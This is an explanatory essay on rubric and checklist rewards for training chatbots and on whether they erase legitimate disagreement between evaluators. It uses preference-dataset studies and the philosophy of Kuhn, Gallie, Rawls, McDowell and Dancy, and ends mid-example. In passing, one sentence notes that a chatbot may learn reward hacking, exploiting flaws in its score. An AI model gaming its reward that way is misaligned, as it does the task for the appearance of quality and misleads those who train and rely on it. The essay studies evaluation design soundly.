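# Do explicit criteria suppress legitimate disagreement between evaluators?

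## How a rubric turns many judgments into one score

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging a piece of work, usually with a weight for each. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays and exams. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now use them to test and train models. A judge checks a response against each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one score. Splitting up a judgment this way can remove carelessness and inconsistency, but it can also remove differences of opinion between careful judges, and readers can't tell from the final score which was removed.

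In one prompt from MultiPref, a public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot responses, a user asks for some acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response warns that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to correct an animal. The other starts listing acceptable ways. Two hypothetical evaluators, Ruth and Daniel, read both closely. Ruth prefers the warning because she thinks a chatbot should not help anyone hit an animal. Daniel prefers the list because he expects the owner to use physical discipline anyway and thinks mild, specific advice will spare the pet something worse. Neither has misread anything, and they would probably still disagree if they spent more time with the two responses.

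*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that real annotators split over this pair and many others. The researchers counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them felt strongly. By that definition, 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref diverge, as do 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset. The researchers read samples of these pairs and traced most of the splits to taste, the preferred level of detail or vague prompts.

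### Pooled preferences as the starting point

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A program can score mathematics or code by checking the answer, but no program can check advice about a pet. For that kind of response, developers usually use a reward model, a second system that learns to score responses from human comparisons. Each annotator sees two responses and gives a holistic judgment, which is one overall preference without separate scores for qualities such as accuracy or tone.

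Most reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley-Terry formula. The model gives response A a reward r_A and response B a reward r_B, and the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Suppose three of four annotators prefer the warning. If the developer trains on all four votes, the best fit for that pair alone is a probability of 0.75, which means a reward gap of ln 3, about 1.1. The formula can't distinguish four people who each lean towards the warning from three who are sure of it and one who is sure of the list. More often, the developer takes the majority vote first, discarding Daniel's vote before training starts. The pair is then recorded as a win for the warning, and a larger reward gap always fits it better, without limit.

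To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. The model predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between responses where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 1.34 points where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Models trained on every annotator's separate label still treated contested pairs much like uncontested ones. A chatbot that learns from such rewards will answer the pet question in one way, depending on whether more annotators agreed with Ruth or Daniel. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, add that in the major public preference datasets either a single annotator labelled each example or the builders merged several labels into one.

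### The rubric reward

Rubrics entered reinforcement learning as a way to score tasks that have no checkable answer, though *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that they also help where one exists, by penalising faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the version that much later work follows. Each prompt x comes with k criteria. Criterion c_j returns 1 if response y meets it and 0 if it does not, and w_j is its weight. The reward is the weight of the criteria met as a share of the total weight:

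r(x, y) = (w_1·c_1 + w_2·c_2 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_k).

Dividing by the total keeps scores comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. The rubric for a checkable mathematics problem is a special case with a single criterion, "matches the known answer", which has weight 1.

One of their medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis in the first four hours. An LLM wrote seven criteria from a reference answer and labeled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrase pitfalls positively, so a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. This rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional item and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. A response that applies the right formula, recommends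 the right dose, explains why the first dose should be partial and avoids the pitfall, but skips the rest, scores 3.6 / 5.3, or 0.68.

One of the essential items requires a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. That figure comes from the reference answer, where it is described as a prudent first step; the full formula gives 780. A doctor who would start with a different dose between the two has no way to record that opinion, because the rubric treats the dose as a matter of fact.

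The formula above is an example of explicit aggregation, in which the judge rules on each criterion separately and the formula combines the rulings. Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, in which an LLM judge reads the prompt, the response and the entire rubric, then gives one rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall in their tests, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. But because the judge weighs the criteria internally, nobody can see how much each one counted, as *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, points out.

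*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a closely related method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback. Given an instruction and several responses of uneven quality, an LLM lists the ways a response could fail as yes/no questions and gives each question an importance from 0 to 100. A large judge model then scores a response on each question 25 times, also from 0 to 100, and the method averages those scores. If a short program can answer the question (does the text contain three commas?), the method includes the program's result in the average too. The weighted average across questions determines which of two responses ranks higher, and that response becomes the "chosen" one in a training pair. The chatbot therefore still learns from pairwise preferences, but they come from a checklist instead of a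 person.

Both groups give similar reasons for preferring criteria. Gunjal and colleagues object that preference-based reward models pick up superficial features such as length, formatting and annotator biases, and need large numbers of comparisons. Viswanathan and colleagues say the reward model's standard of quality may be arbitrary, which can lead to reward hacking, where the chatbot learns to exploit flaws in the score. They also argue that an LLM judge without criteria has to work out what matters in each response. These are good reasons when annotators share a standard that the reward model misses, but they are weaker when annotators don't share one, because "annotator bias" might mean either a weakness for bullet points or Daniel's view of pet owners.

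The results support the narrower claim. Training on checklists improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks that Viswanathan and colleagues used, and no other method they tried did so. But on one of them, a general conversation test called AlpacaEval, checklists raised the win rate only from 33.5% to 36.2%, while a leading preference-based reward model raised it to 44.8%. Checklist scores were also worse at predicting which of two responses the benchmark RewardBench marks as preferred, with 71.4% accuracy on safety questions against the reward model's 93.0%. In the medical and scientific tests of Gunjal and colleagues, rubric rewards beat an LLM judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. They did not train a preference-based reward model for comparison, so their case against such models rests on earlier work. Every benchmark here scores a chatbot against a single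 standard, so a method could do well on all of them whether it kept Daniel's view or erased it.

### Where evaluators can differ

Two evaluators may score the same response differently because they disagree about which considerations should count (criterion choice), how much each should count against the others (weighting), or whether the response meets a given criterion (application). They may also use the scale differently. Some people give high marks freely and others almost never do, even when they think the same of the work.

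A hypothetical rubric for the pet question shows how much each can matter. It has three criteria: the response discourages harm to the animal (weight 1.0), answers what the user asked (0.7) and is clear (0.3). The judge initially rules that the warning meets the criteria on harm and clarity, and that the list meets those on answering and clarity.

| Change to the rubric or verdicts | Warning | List |
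|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Criterion choice: drop "answers what the user asked" | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Weighting: swap the weights 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Application: rule that the listed methods do no harm | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Daniel can get his preferred result by changing only the weights or only one verdict, and someone who saw just his final score could not tell which he had done. Differences in how judges use the scale can also change the result, even when the judges agree about the responses and the weights. Suppose judges give graded marks, and a strict judge awards two thirds of what a generous one would. If the strict judge scores both responses, their order stays the same. If the strict judge scores the warning and the generous one scores the list, the warning drops from 0.65 to 0.43 and loses to the list at 0.50.

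Every training method settles these matters somewhere, and the table below shows who or what does the settling.

| Source of difference | Reward model on pooled preferences | Gunjal and colleagues | Viswanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion choice | Each annotator, privately, at every comparison | An LLM, from one reference answer per prompt | An LLM, from uneven sample responses, plus one item that the researchers wrote for every prompt |
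| Weighting | Each annotator; the majority prevails | The researchers, with one number per label; under implicit aggregation, the judge model | An LLM, for each item |
| Application | Each annotator | One judge model, yes or no | One judge model, helped by programs |
| Use of the scale | Drops out, since annotators only pick a winner | Becomes the judge's threshold for a yes | The judge model's habits, steadied by averaging |

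With pooled preferences, people differ over which criteria matter, how much weight each deserves and how to apply them, and the developer combines their votes afterwards. With a rubric, the developer chooses the criteria and usually the weights before the chatbot has produced any responses to score, then has one judge apply them. Any pooling therefore happens earlier, and often there is none because one LLM wrote the list of criteria.

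Viswanathan and colleagues added the same item to every checklist because their chatbot had started to produce overviews of a response instead of the response itself. The item requires a response to address the request "without excessive or off-topic information" and to suit its context, and it carries the maximum weight of 100. The fix is sensible, but it leaves one judge model, across 130,000 checklists, to determine how much information is excessive, a question on which human annotators disagree. Length and detail played a part in 38% of the diverging cases in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, more than any other cause that Zhang and colleagues identified.

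Whether evaluators apply a criterion the same way depends on the criterion. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 600 yes/no verdicts by the model GPT-4o with human verdicts and found 90.9% agreement, weighted by importance. Mismatches were concentrated in softer criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity, and were rarer when the criterion was a hard fact or constraint. A word like "complete" leaves evaluators to decide how much is enough, so some of their disagreement over standards reappears in their verdicts.

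### Disagreement, noise and ambiguity

Only some of these differences should be preserved. Legitimate disagreement is a difference that would remain between informed, careful evaluators because their values or reasonable interpretations differ. Noise is unwanted variation from inattention, misunderstanding, mood or inconsistent use of a scale. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise more precisely as a mismatch between the label a person reports and that person's own judgment. Ambiguity lies in the task. For example, HelpSteer2 annotators disagreed about the right response to a user who told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, since the user may have wanted it to behave like one or to describe itself as one. The user could have settled that dispute by adding a sentence, but more detail about the pet would not resolve Ruth and Daniel's disagreement.

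Ambiguity and legitimate disagreement can overlap. Until the user clarifies the PostgreSQL prompt, an evaluator who chooses either reading has made no mistake. This is partly why researchers have grouped these cases together. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) coined the term "human label variation" to cover genuine disagreement, subjectivity and cases where more than one answer is plausible, as opposed to plain error.

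*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer breakdown, borrowed from the theory of psychological testing. A label depends on what the item means to people in general, how the particular annotator interprets it, how difficult or ambiguous it is, the annotator's stable habits across items, and the circumstances of the moment. If one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, they differ in interpretation. If both waver over "Oh, that's just perfect", the sentence is ambiguous. The paper counts a general tendency to be strict as a habit, which it treats as measurement error, but counts different thresholds for offensiveness as interpretation. A few labels from each person will rarely be enough to tell these two apart. A stable view is also not necessarily legitimate. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator without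 medical knowledge twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D.

Counting disagreements cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose two evaluators compare 100 pairs of responses and disagree on 32.

- They may have settled views that differ on 32 pairs. Asked again a month later, each gives the same 100 answers.
- They may share one standard and slip at random on one pair in five. The chance that exactly one of them slips is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Asked again, each repeats the earlier answer on about 68 pairs.
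- They may agree about 36 clear pairs and pick a reading at random on 64 ambiguous ones, which again produces about 32 disagreements. Asked again, each repeats about 68 answers.

Asking the same person twice therefore reveals settled differences that the count alone hid. To tell ambiguity from carelessness, the researcher also has to look at which pairs people change their answers on. Changes that cluster on certain pairs suggest ambiguity rather than carelessness, which tends to scatter them, though careless changes can also cluster because tired people make more mistakes on hard items.

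In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then to label them again two weeks later. The researchers had picked items that divided earlier annotators. The workers matched one another 66.7% of the time and matched their own earlier labels only 74.2% of the time. If they had all drawn answers at random from the same mix, the two figures would be about equal, so the 7.5-point gap is a rough estimate of how much disagreement came from stable differences between workers. That is much smaller than the roughly one quarter of labels that workers changed. Two experts then marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they barely agreed with each other, and their marks did not explain the workers' pattern of agreement. The experiment is small and does not involve chatbot responses, but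 it is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a split vote as a disagreement about values.

Disagreement between annotators can contain both errors and legitimate variation. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset designed to separate the two, had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences and give their reasons, then later review their own and one another's labels. Items had an average of 1.50 different labels after annotators discarded their own labels that they no longer accepted, and 1.28 after their colleagues had also rejected labels. The lower figure may exclude legitimate labels, since colleagues can reject a minority reading simply because it is not theirs. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the dataset and found that the link between ambiguity and error depends on how error is defined. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, the odds of one were about nine times as high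 on ambiguous items as on others. When it meant a label that the annotator later disowned, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Their marker of ambiguity comes from the labels themselves, so the ninefold figure is partly circular. The reversal still matters, because a developer who measures quality by closeness to the consensus will mark down annotators for minority labels they still stand by.

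Labels for factual questions also contain plenty of noise. People who relabelled preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) without help from an LLM matched the verified human label on 81% of objective items and 76% of subjective ones. Even so, according to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), most research treats label variation as either all noise or all genuine disagreement. The mix also depends on the instructions, because annotators told to follow the guidelines (prescriptive labelling) will show less of their own opinion than annotators told to give it (descriptive labelling).

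### Measuring agreement with kappa

Many of the studies that bear on rubrics report agreement as kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two evaluators would reach by chance. With p_o for the observed share of agreement and p_e for the share expected by chance,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose Ruth and Daniel check 100 responses against the criterion "answers what the user asked". Both say yes to 70 and both say no to 10. Ruth alone says yes to 10 more, and Daniel alone to another 10. Their observed agreement is therefore 0.80. Each says yes 80% of the time, so if they answered at random at those rates, their expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

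If the evaluators had agreed on 40 yeses and 40 noes instead, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.60. Kappa can therefore be low even when evaluators rarely disagree, if nearly every response meets the criterion. It also depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, describes a version in which each observer tosses a fair coin, which gives the original 70-and-10 example a kappa of 0.60 too. Both problems make it risky to compare kappas between studies.

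For ordered ratings, a weighted kappa penalises large differences more than small ones. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which are low by any common rule of thumb. When three of the researchers sorted 50 diverging pairs from each dataset by cause, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, so there was some disagreement about the causes too. Like a simple count, kappa doesn't show why agreement rose. If a rubric raises it from 0.3 to 0.6, evaluators may have stopped making slips or stopped using their own standards.

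### Two comparisons

A developer who gives up a rubric will normally use a reward model trained on pooled preferences instead, which still leaves Ruth and Daniel with one standard. The relevant evidence therefore compares the two methods on the same contested prompts and tracks what happens to the minority view. A rubric could do worse because someone fixes the criteria before any evaluator gives a judgment, or better because Daniel can find the criterion on which he lost and argue for a different weight, which nobody can do with the internals of a reward model.

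The other comparison is between a rubric and a method that keeps evaluators separate, either by storing each person's weights and verdicts or by training a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of judgments instead of one score. Even with such a method, the chatbot must send the pet owner one response. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue a single binding ruling by majority and record the dissenting opinions. If developers can identify the contested prompts from separate records but not from a pooled rubric with the same criteria, then the pooling causes the damage, and they could keep the criteria.

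## Philosophical reasons to expect disagreement under shared criteria

Philosophers of science and politics have argued that people who accept the same criteria can reach different verdicts without anyone making a mistake. If that is the only problem, a developer could give each evaluator a separate rubric. This solution assumes that a rubric can express what each evaluator thinks, but some moral philosophers argue that no list of criteria captures even one person's good judgment. If they are right, separate rubrics would also leave out part of each evaluator's judgment.

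### Shared criteria in science

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1977) listed five criteria that he thought scientists share for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency (internally and with other accepted theories), broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. But each criterion is imprecise, so people can legitimately differ about how it applies to a case, and the criteria often conflict.

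His main example is the sixteenth-century choice between Copernicus, who had the Earth move around the Sun, and Ptolemy, who put a stationary Earth at the centre. At first neither system was more accurate. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain why stones fall and how pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what an astronomer meant by simplicity. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but explaining the rough pattern of its motion took one circle for Copernicus and two for Ptolemy.

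Suppose two astronomers compare the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems on accuracy, consistency and simplicity alone. Both judge the systems equally accurate and the Ptolemaic system more consistent. The first astronomer measures simplicity by the labour of calculation and finds the systems equally simple, so the Ptolemaic system comes out ahead whatever the weights. The second counts circles and finds the Copernican system simpler, so it comes out ahead if simplicity has more weight than consistency. The astronomers share the same three criteria but can disagree about how to apply them and how to weight them.

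A more detailed rubric would not necessarily remove the disagreement. The oxygen theory of combustion could explain how weights change in reactions, while the older phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A rubric writer could replace "accurate" with one criterion for explaining weight changes and another for explaining the likeness of metals. Chemists on both sides would then agree on how each theory did on each criterion, but disagree about which criterion should count for more.

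Kuhn also thought this variation was good for science. A new theory usually needs years of work before anyone can judge it fairly, and someone has to believe in it enough to do that work. If all scientists used one formula, they would all abandon the old theory too early or all stay with it too long. Copernicus's system became more accurate than Ptolemy's only when Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kepler had chosen it for reasons other than accuracy, and Kuhn notes that without someone like Kepler, Copernicus's work might have been forgotten.

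That benefit depends on people acting on their different judgments and on later evidence showing who was right. Daniel's approach to the pet question can't be tested this way unless some chatbot gives his answer and somebody finds out what owners do next. Even then, the evidence would settle only whether mild advice spares animals something worse. Ruth might still think that a chatbot should not help anyone hit an animal. Kuhn's argument therefore supports different developers using different standards more than it supports any one developer blending them.

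### Concepts that people keep contesting

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people will always dispute the proper use of terms such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice", and that they can do so with respectable arguments and evidence. These disputes differ from those over most scientific theories, which nearly everyone eventually abandons.

Gallie explains the idea with an invented sport, something like skittles, in which teams compete to be recognised as the side that plays best. Every bowler needs some speed, direction, height, swerve and spin, but one team builds its play around speed and another around direction. There are no points or official judges, so each team's supporters call it the champions and try to persuade others. All the teams have modelled themselves on the same admired predecessor, but they disagree about which of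 its qualities mattered most. Gallie thought a points system for this sport would be difficult or impossible to run, because there is no general principle for comparing an advance in speed with an advance in direction.

He treats democracy similarly. It can mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove governments, that citizens of every race, creed and sex have an equal chance to lead, or that ordinary people take a continuous part in politics. Two people can accept all three criteria but weight them differently, and so rank the same countries differently.

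Gallie gives seven conditions for a concept of this kind. People must use it to praise an achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts in different orders without absurdity, and the achievement must be open to changes that nobody can predict. People who use the concept must also know that others contest their use and have some grasp of the others' criteria. The last two conditions are meant to rule out cases where people are merely using one word for two different things. The rivals must accept a common model, like the admired team, and it must be plausible that their competition keeps developing what was good in that model.

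"Helpful", the quality HelpSteer2's annotators scored, easily meets Gallie's first four conditions. It is a term of praise, it covers accuracy, completeness and tact among other things, people rank these differently, and nobody knows what users will want from a chatbot in five years. It meets the other conditions less well, because annotators who work alone never learn why others disagree with them, and they have no agreed model of a helpful response. Gallie defends rival uses of a concept because the rivals push one another to do better, but he admits that the contest can do too much harm, for instance if arguments about democracy mostly inflame conflict between nations. A dataset that stores Ruth's and Daniel's votes separately records their disagreement but gives neither a chance to persuade the other.

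Gallie wrote about a particular class of concepts, but the political philosopher John Rawls thought that reasonable people would disagree much more widely. In *Political Liberalism* (2005), he calls the causes of such disagreement the burdens of judgment. Evidence can be conflicting and hard to assess. People who agree about which considerations matter may still weigh them differently. Concepts are vague, so hard cases require interpretation. People's different experiences also affect how they weigh evidence and values. Rawls distinguishes these causes from prejudice, self-interest and bad reasoning, much as a careful developer would distinguish legitimate disagreement from noise.

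Rawls thought that citizens who disagree still need common laws, and that because they can rarely expect unanimity, a reasonable constitution must include voting. By the same reasoning, a single rubric could be acceptable if the people who disagree about its weights had a fair way to settle them. Neither Gunjal and colleagues nor Viswanathan and colleagues had such a procedure. Voting could be one, although separate votes on each criterion can produce a verdict that most voters reject. The comparison with law is limited because Rawls was writing about state power, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot can often use another.

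### Judgment without a code

Kuhn, Gallie and Rawls leave open whether each person could write an accurate rubric for their own use. In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) argues that nobody could do this for an adult moral outlook. He starts with kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that somebody has a right, even though respecting it will upset someone else. A reliably kind person therefore has to recognise when fairness should decide the matter. McDowell extends this point to every other virtue and concludes that a good person has a single complex sensitivity to what a situation requires, which no set of rules can replace. However thoughtfully someone writes a code, there will be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules" seems wrong to the person who wrote them.

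McDowell rejects fixed rankings of concerns for the same reason. Someone might be right to miss a party to comfort a friend, but no ranking made in advance could give concern for a friend the right priority in every situation. He also denies that a good person always decides by weighing reasons against each other. In his view, when courage requires someone to face a danger, the danger stops being a reason to run away, rather than being outweighed by a stronger reason. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because a criterion adds the same amount to the score of every response that meets it, whatever else is true of the response.

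McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the worry that judgment without a rule is arbitrary. Someone who has been adding 2 correctly reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is following the same procedure. His earlier answers were compatible with this continuation too. McDowell thinks that even in arithmetic, people normally continue in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what. If he is right, a judge who decides whether a response is "clear" relies on that shared sense as much as one who gives an overall verdict, so breaking a judgment into criteria does not remove the dependence.

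McDowell believes that virtue is a kind of knowledge, so his argument does not defend disagreement itself. When one person has run out of arguments and can only say "But don't you see?", he thinks there may still be a right answer that the other person is missing. This gives a developer a reason to trust a very good judge's holistic judgment over a checklist, but no reason to trust the majority vote of whichever annotators happened to be available.

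### When a feature changes sides

Jonathan Dancy is a leading particularist, which means he denies that moral judgment depends on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that a consideration that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or make no difference at all. He calls this the holism of reasons. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against an intrusive law it can be a reason to do it. Dancy thinks the same is true of evidence. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for a person who has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, it is a reason to believe it is blue.

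Most rubric items are what Dancy calls contributory principles, which hold that a feature always makes an action better, or always makes it worse, though other features may outweigh it. W. D. Ross defended principles of this kind in 1930, including duties such as gratitude. But he did not think it useful to look for exceptionless rules about what to do overall, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). A rubric with fixed weights goes further than his theory, because it specifies both what counts and how to combine it.

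A hypothetical medical rubric shows how the same feature can count for a response in one case and against it in another. The rubric has three criteria: the response is accurate (weight 1.0), states the five-year survival rate (0.7) and is kind (0.3). A patient with cancer asks a chatbot to help her choose between two treatments. One response gives the survival rate for each treatment, and the other leaves the rates out. The judge finds both responses accurate and kind, so the first scores 1.00 and the second 0.65. That ranking seems right, because she needs the rates to choose.

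A week later she writes that she has seen the numbers, doesn't want to read them again tonight, and would like help telling her sister about the diagnosis. Again one response includes the survival rate and the other leaves it out, and the judge finds both accurate and kind. The scores are still 1.00 and 0.65, but this time including the survival rate makes the response worse.

Changing the weight cannot fix this. If w is the weight on stating the survival rate, the response that states it scores w / (1.3 + w) higher in both conversations. Any positive weight therefore gives the wrong order in the second conversation, a small negative weight gives the wrong order in the first, and a weight of zero produces a tie in both.

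### What generalists reply

A rubric writer could fix the criterion in the example by changing it to "states the survival rate if the patient wants it and leaves it out if she does not". The right response then scores higher each time, by 1.00 to 0.65. Generalists answer particularists in a similar way. They argue that a principle can include the conditions under which a feature matters, so principles don't fail just because a feature counts in favor of an action in one case and against it in another.

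Generalists can also reply that the examples rely on superficial reasons. The survival rate matters only because it helps the patient decide, so it stops mattering when it no longer helps. The rubric writer could keep the original criteria, have the judge rule that repeating the figure was unkind, and raise the weight of kindness from 0.3 to 0.8. The response without the figure then wins the second conversation by 0.72 to 0.68. Some deeper reasons also seem always to count in the same direction. It is hard to think of a case in which an animal's suffering does not count at all against the action that causes it. If that is right, Daniel can give harm to the pet less weight than Ruth does, but he cannot reasonably leave it out.

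Dancy can accept that a few reasons are constant, since he denies only that moral thought depends on having them. In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, his two-part paper with Richard Holton, Garrett Cullity describes an intermediate view, weak particularism, which holds that some considerations count in favour in one case and against in another, while others always count the same way. Someone who held this view could use rubrics freely for the constant considerations but would need to be careful with the rest.

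Gunjal et al. and Viswanathan et al. avoid much of the problem by having an LLM write new criteria for each prompt, so a criterion has to keep its direction only within one conversation. The objection still applies to criteria shared by every prompt, such as the item about excessive information that Viswanathan et al. added to all their checklists. Features can also interact within a single response. A survival rate alone might frighten the patient, but it could help her if the response explained that the figure came from people treated years ago.

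These repairs make the criteria harder to apply. Anyone can see whether a response contains a percentage, but whether the patient wants to know it is a matter of interpretation, and two careful judges could disagree about someone who writes "just tell me I'll be all right". Criteria that cover more situations generally take more judgment to apply, which fits the mismatches that Xie and colleagues found on softer criteria. Experiments have also found that people asked about the facts of a case can reach different verdicts from people asked whether it breaks a rule. Generalists may be right that principles can cover every case, but evaluators may still disagree a good deal about how to apply those principles.

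The encyclopedia's survey also distinguishes principles that explain why something is right from principles that help people act. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor. A principle can be a good guide even if applying it takes judgment. McDowell's argument is compatible with using a rubric as this kind of guide, as when a teacher marks essays with one but overrules the total when it looks wrong. During reinforcement learning, usually nobody overrules the total, so the chatbot learns to do whatever the formula rewards, even in cases the rubric's writer would have treated as exceptions. A reward model has the same weakness wherever it predicts people's preferences badly.

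### Contesting a written standard

Rubrics also let people see the standard and object to it, an advantage that has little to do with accuracy. Suppose an evaluator gives lower marks to responses in informal English, perhaps without realising it. If he gives only holistic judgments, the records show which responses he preferred but not why. With a rubric, he must either rule that an informal response fails one of the listed criteria, which a colleague can check, or propose a criterion that requires formal English, which other people can reject. He might still hide the bias by marking informal responses as unclear, but a colleague could test for this by giving him formal and informal versions of the same answer and comparing his rulings on clarity.

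Particularists would deny that holistic judgment has to be unexplained. Dancy points out that people can argue about a hard case by comparing it with simpler ones, and McDowell thinks that a skilful description can help someone see a case differently. Daniel could defend his vote by describing an owner who received only a warning and then hit the animal much harder. A standard preference dataset would not record that argument, but a developer could ask annotators for their reasons along with their votes. The lack of explanation is therefore a fault in how developers collect preferences, and they could correct some of it without adopting rubrics. It would still be hard to tell how much any of those reasons had influenced the reward model.

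Gallie's account of healthy disagreement also partly supports written criteria. In his example, rival supporters compete over what should count as playing well, which they can't do without knowing one another's standards. Rawls similarly wanted citizens to justify basic political decisions with reasons that people of different religions and philosophies could share.

Publishing a rubric is not enough if the developer ignores objections, or if the rubric contains thousands of criteria that nobody has time to read. No member of the public could review every checklist that Viswanathan and colleagues generated. Written standards also favour people who are good at explaining themselves. McDowell's kind person may lack the concept of kindness and think of a kind act simply as "the thing to do". If a developer changed its rubrics only in response to written arguments, an annotator like that would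 have little influence, however good her judgment.

### One rubric for everyone, or any rubric

The arguments from Kuhn, Gallie and Rawls count against using one rubric for everyone, and equally against a reward model trained on pooled preferences. Suppose a developer instead let each evaluator write a personal rubric, with their own weights and interpretation of each criterion, and stored the scores separately. Kuhn's astronomers could each record what they meant by simplicity. Gallie's supporters could weight speed or direction as they liked, though they would have to revise their rubrics as the game developed. Evaluators would also keep the differences in weighting and interpretation that Rawls describes.

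Personal rubrics would not answer McDowell or Dancy, who are concerned with the gap between a rubric and its own author's judgment. A reward model trained on pooled preferences may do better. With enough examples, it could learn that mentioning a survival rate improves one conversation and spoils another, even if nobody had stated the condition. The philosophical arguments therefore suggest that pooled preferences may handle context better than rubrics, but not that they preserve disagreement better.

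A researcher could measure how large the gap is for a particular person. Suppose Daniel writes a rubric and then gives holistic judgments on 100 new pairs of responses. When the researcher asks him again later, he repeats 82 of his answers. That is what one would expect if he slips at random on one pair in ten, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A rubric that captured his settled view perfectly would then match about 90 of his original answers. If it matches only 75, the share m of pairs on which it agrees with his settled view satisfies

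0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.75,

which gives m ≈ 0.81. The rubric gets his settled view wrong on about 19 pairs in 100. Daniel may just have written it badly, so the researcher should show him the mismatches and let him revise it. If his new version does no better on another 100 pairs, and further attempts fail too, McDowell's explanation becomes more plausible.

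## What the mathematics of pooling shows

Listing criteria doesn't suppress disagreement by itself. If Daniel's rubric matches his settled view and Ruth's matches hers, a developer who keeps the two rubrics separate preserves both views. A rubric loses part of a person's judgment when its formula can't express how that person combines the criteria. Merging several people's weights or verdicts into one set can lose much more.

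### What one person's rubric can record

With k yes/no criteria, there are 2^k possible combinations of verdicts. If an evaluator's overall judgment depends only on these verdicts, giving each combination its own score would reproduce that judgment exactly. Three criteria would need 8 scores and seven would need 128, so rubric writers use a weighted sum, which needs only one number per criterion.

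Some judgments don't fit a weighted sum, as the survival rate in the cancer patient's two conversations showed, but extra criteria can make them fit. A third evaluator, Amira, might think specific advice about disciplining a pet is useful alongside a warning and dangerous without one. She scores advice with a warning at 1.0, a warning alone at 0.6, a response with neither at 0.3 and advice alone at 0. Advice adds 0.4 if there is a warning and subtracts 0.3 if there isn't, so no single weight for advice is right. She can fix this by adding a third criterion, "gives both". Starting from 0.3, she would subtract 0.3 for advice, add 0.3 for a warning and add 0.7 for both. Combined criteria like this let a weighted sum match any list of scores, but a complete set for seven basic criteria would have 127 items.

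A plain sum is often accurate enough. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) describes an experiment in which the value of an ellipse was its size times its eccentricity, plus eccentricity times greyness, plus size times greyness. An equally weighted sum of the three measurements correlated at 0.97 with the true value. This worked because a higher measurement never lowered the value, whatever the other two were. Amira's view of advice lacks that property, and so does the survival rate. A weighted sum can work well when the context changes only how much a feature helps, but not when it changes whether the feature helps at all.

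### The discursive dilemma

Pooling causes trouble even when everyone agrees on the criteria and on how to combine them. Ruth, Daniel and Amira all think that a response is acceptable only if it is accurate and not preachy. They read one response and reach these verdicts:

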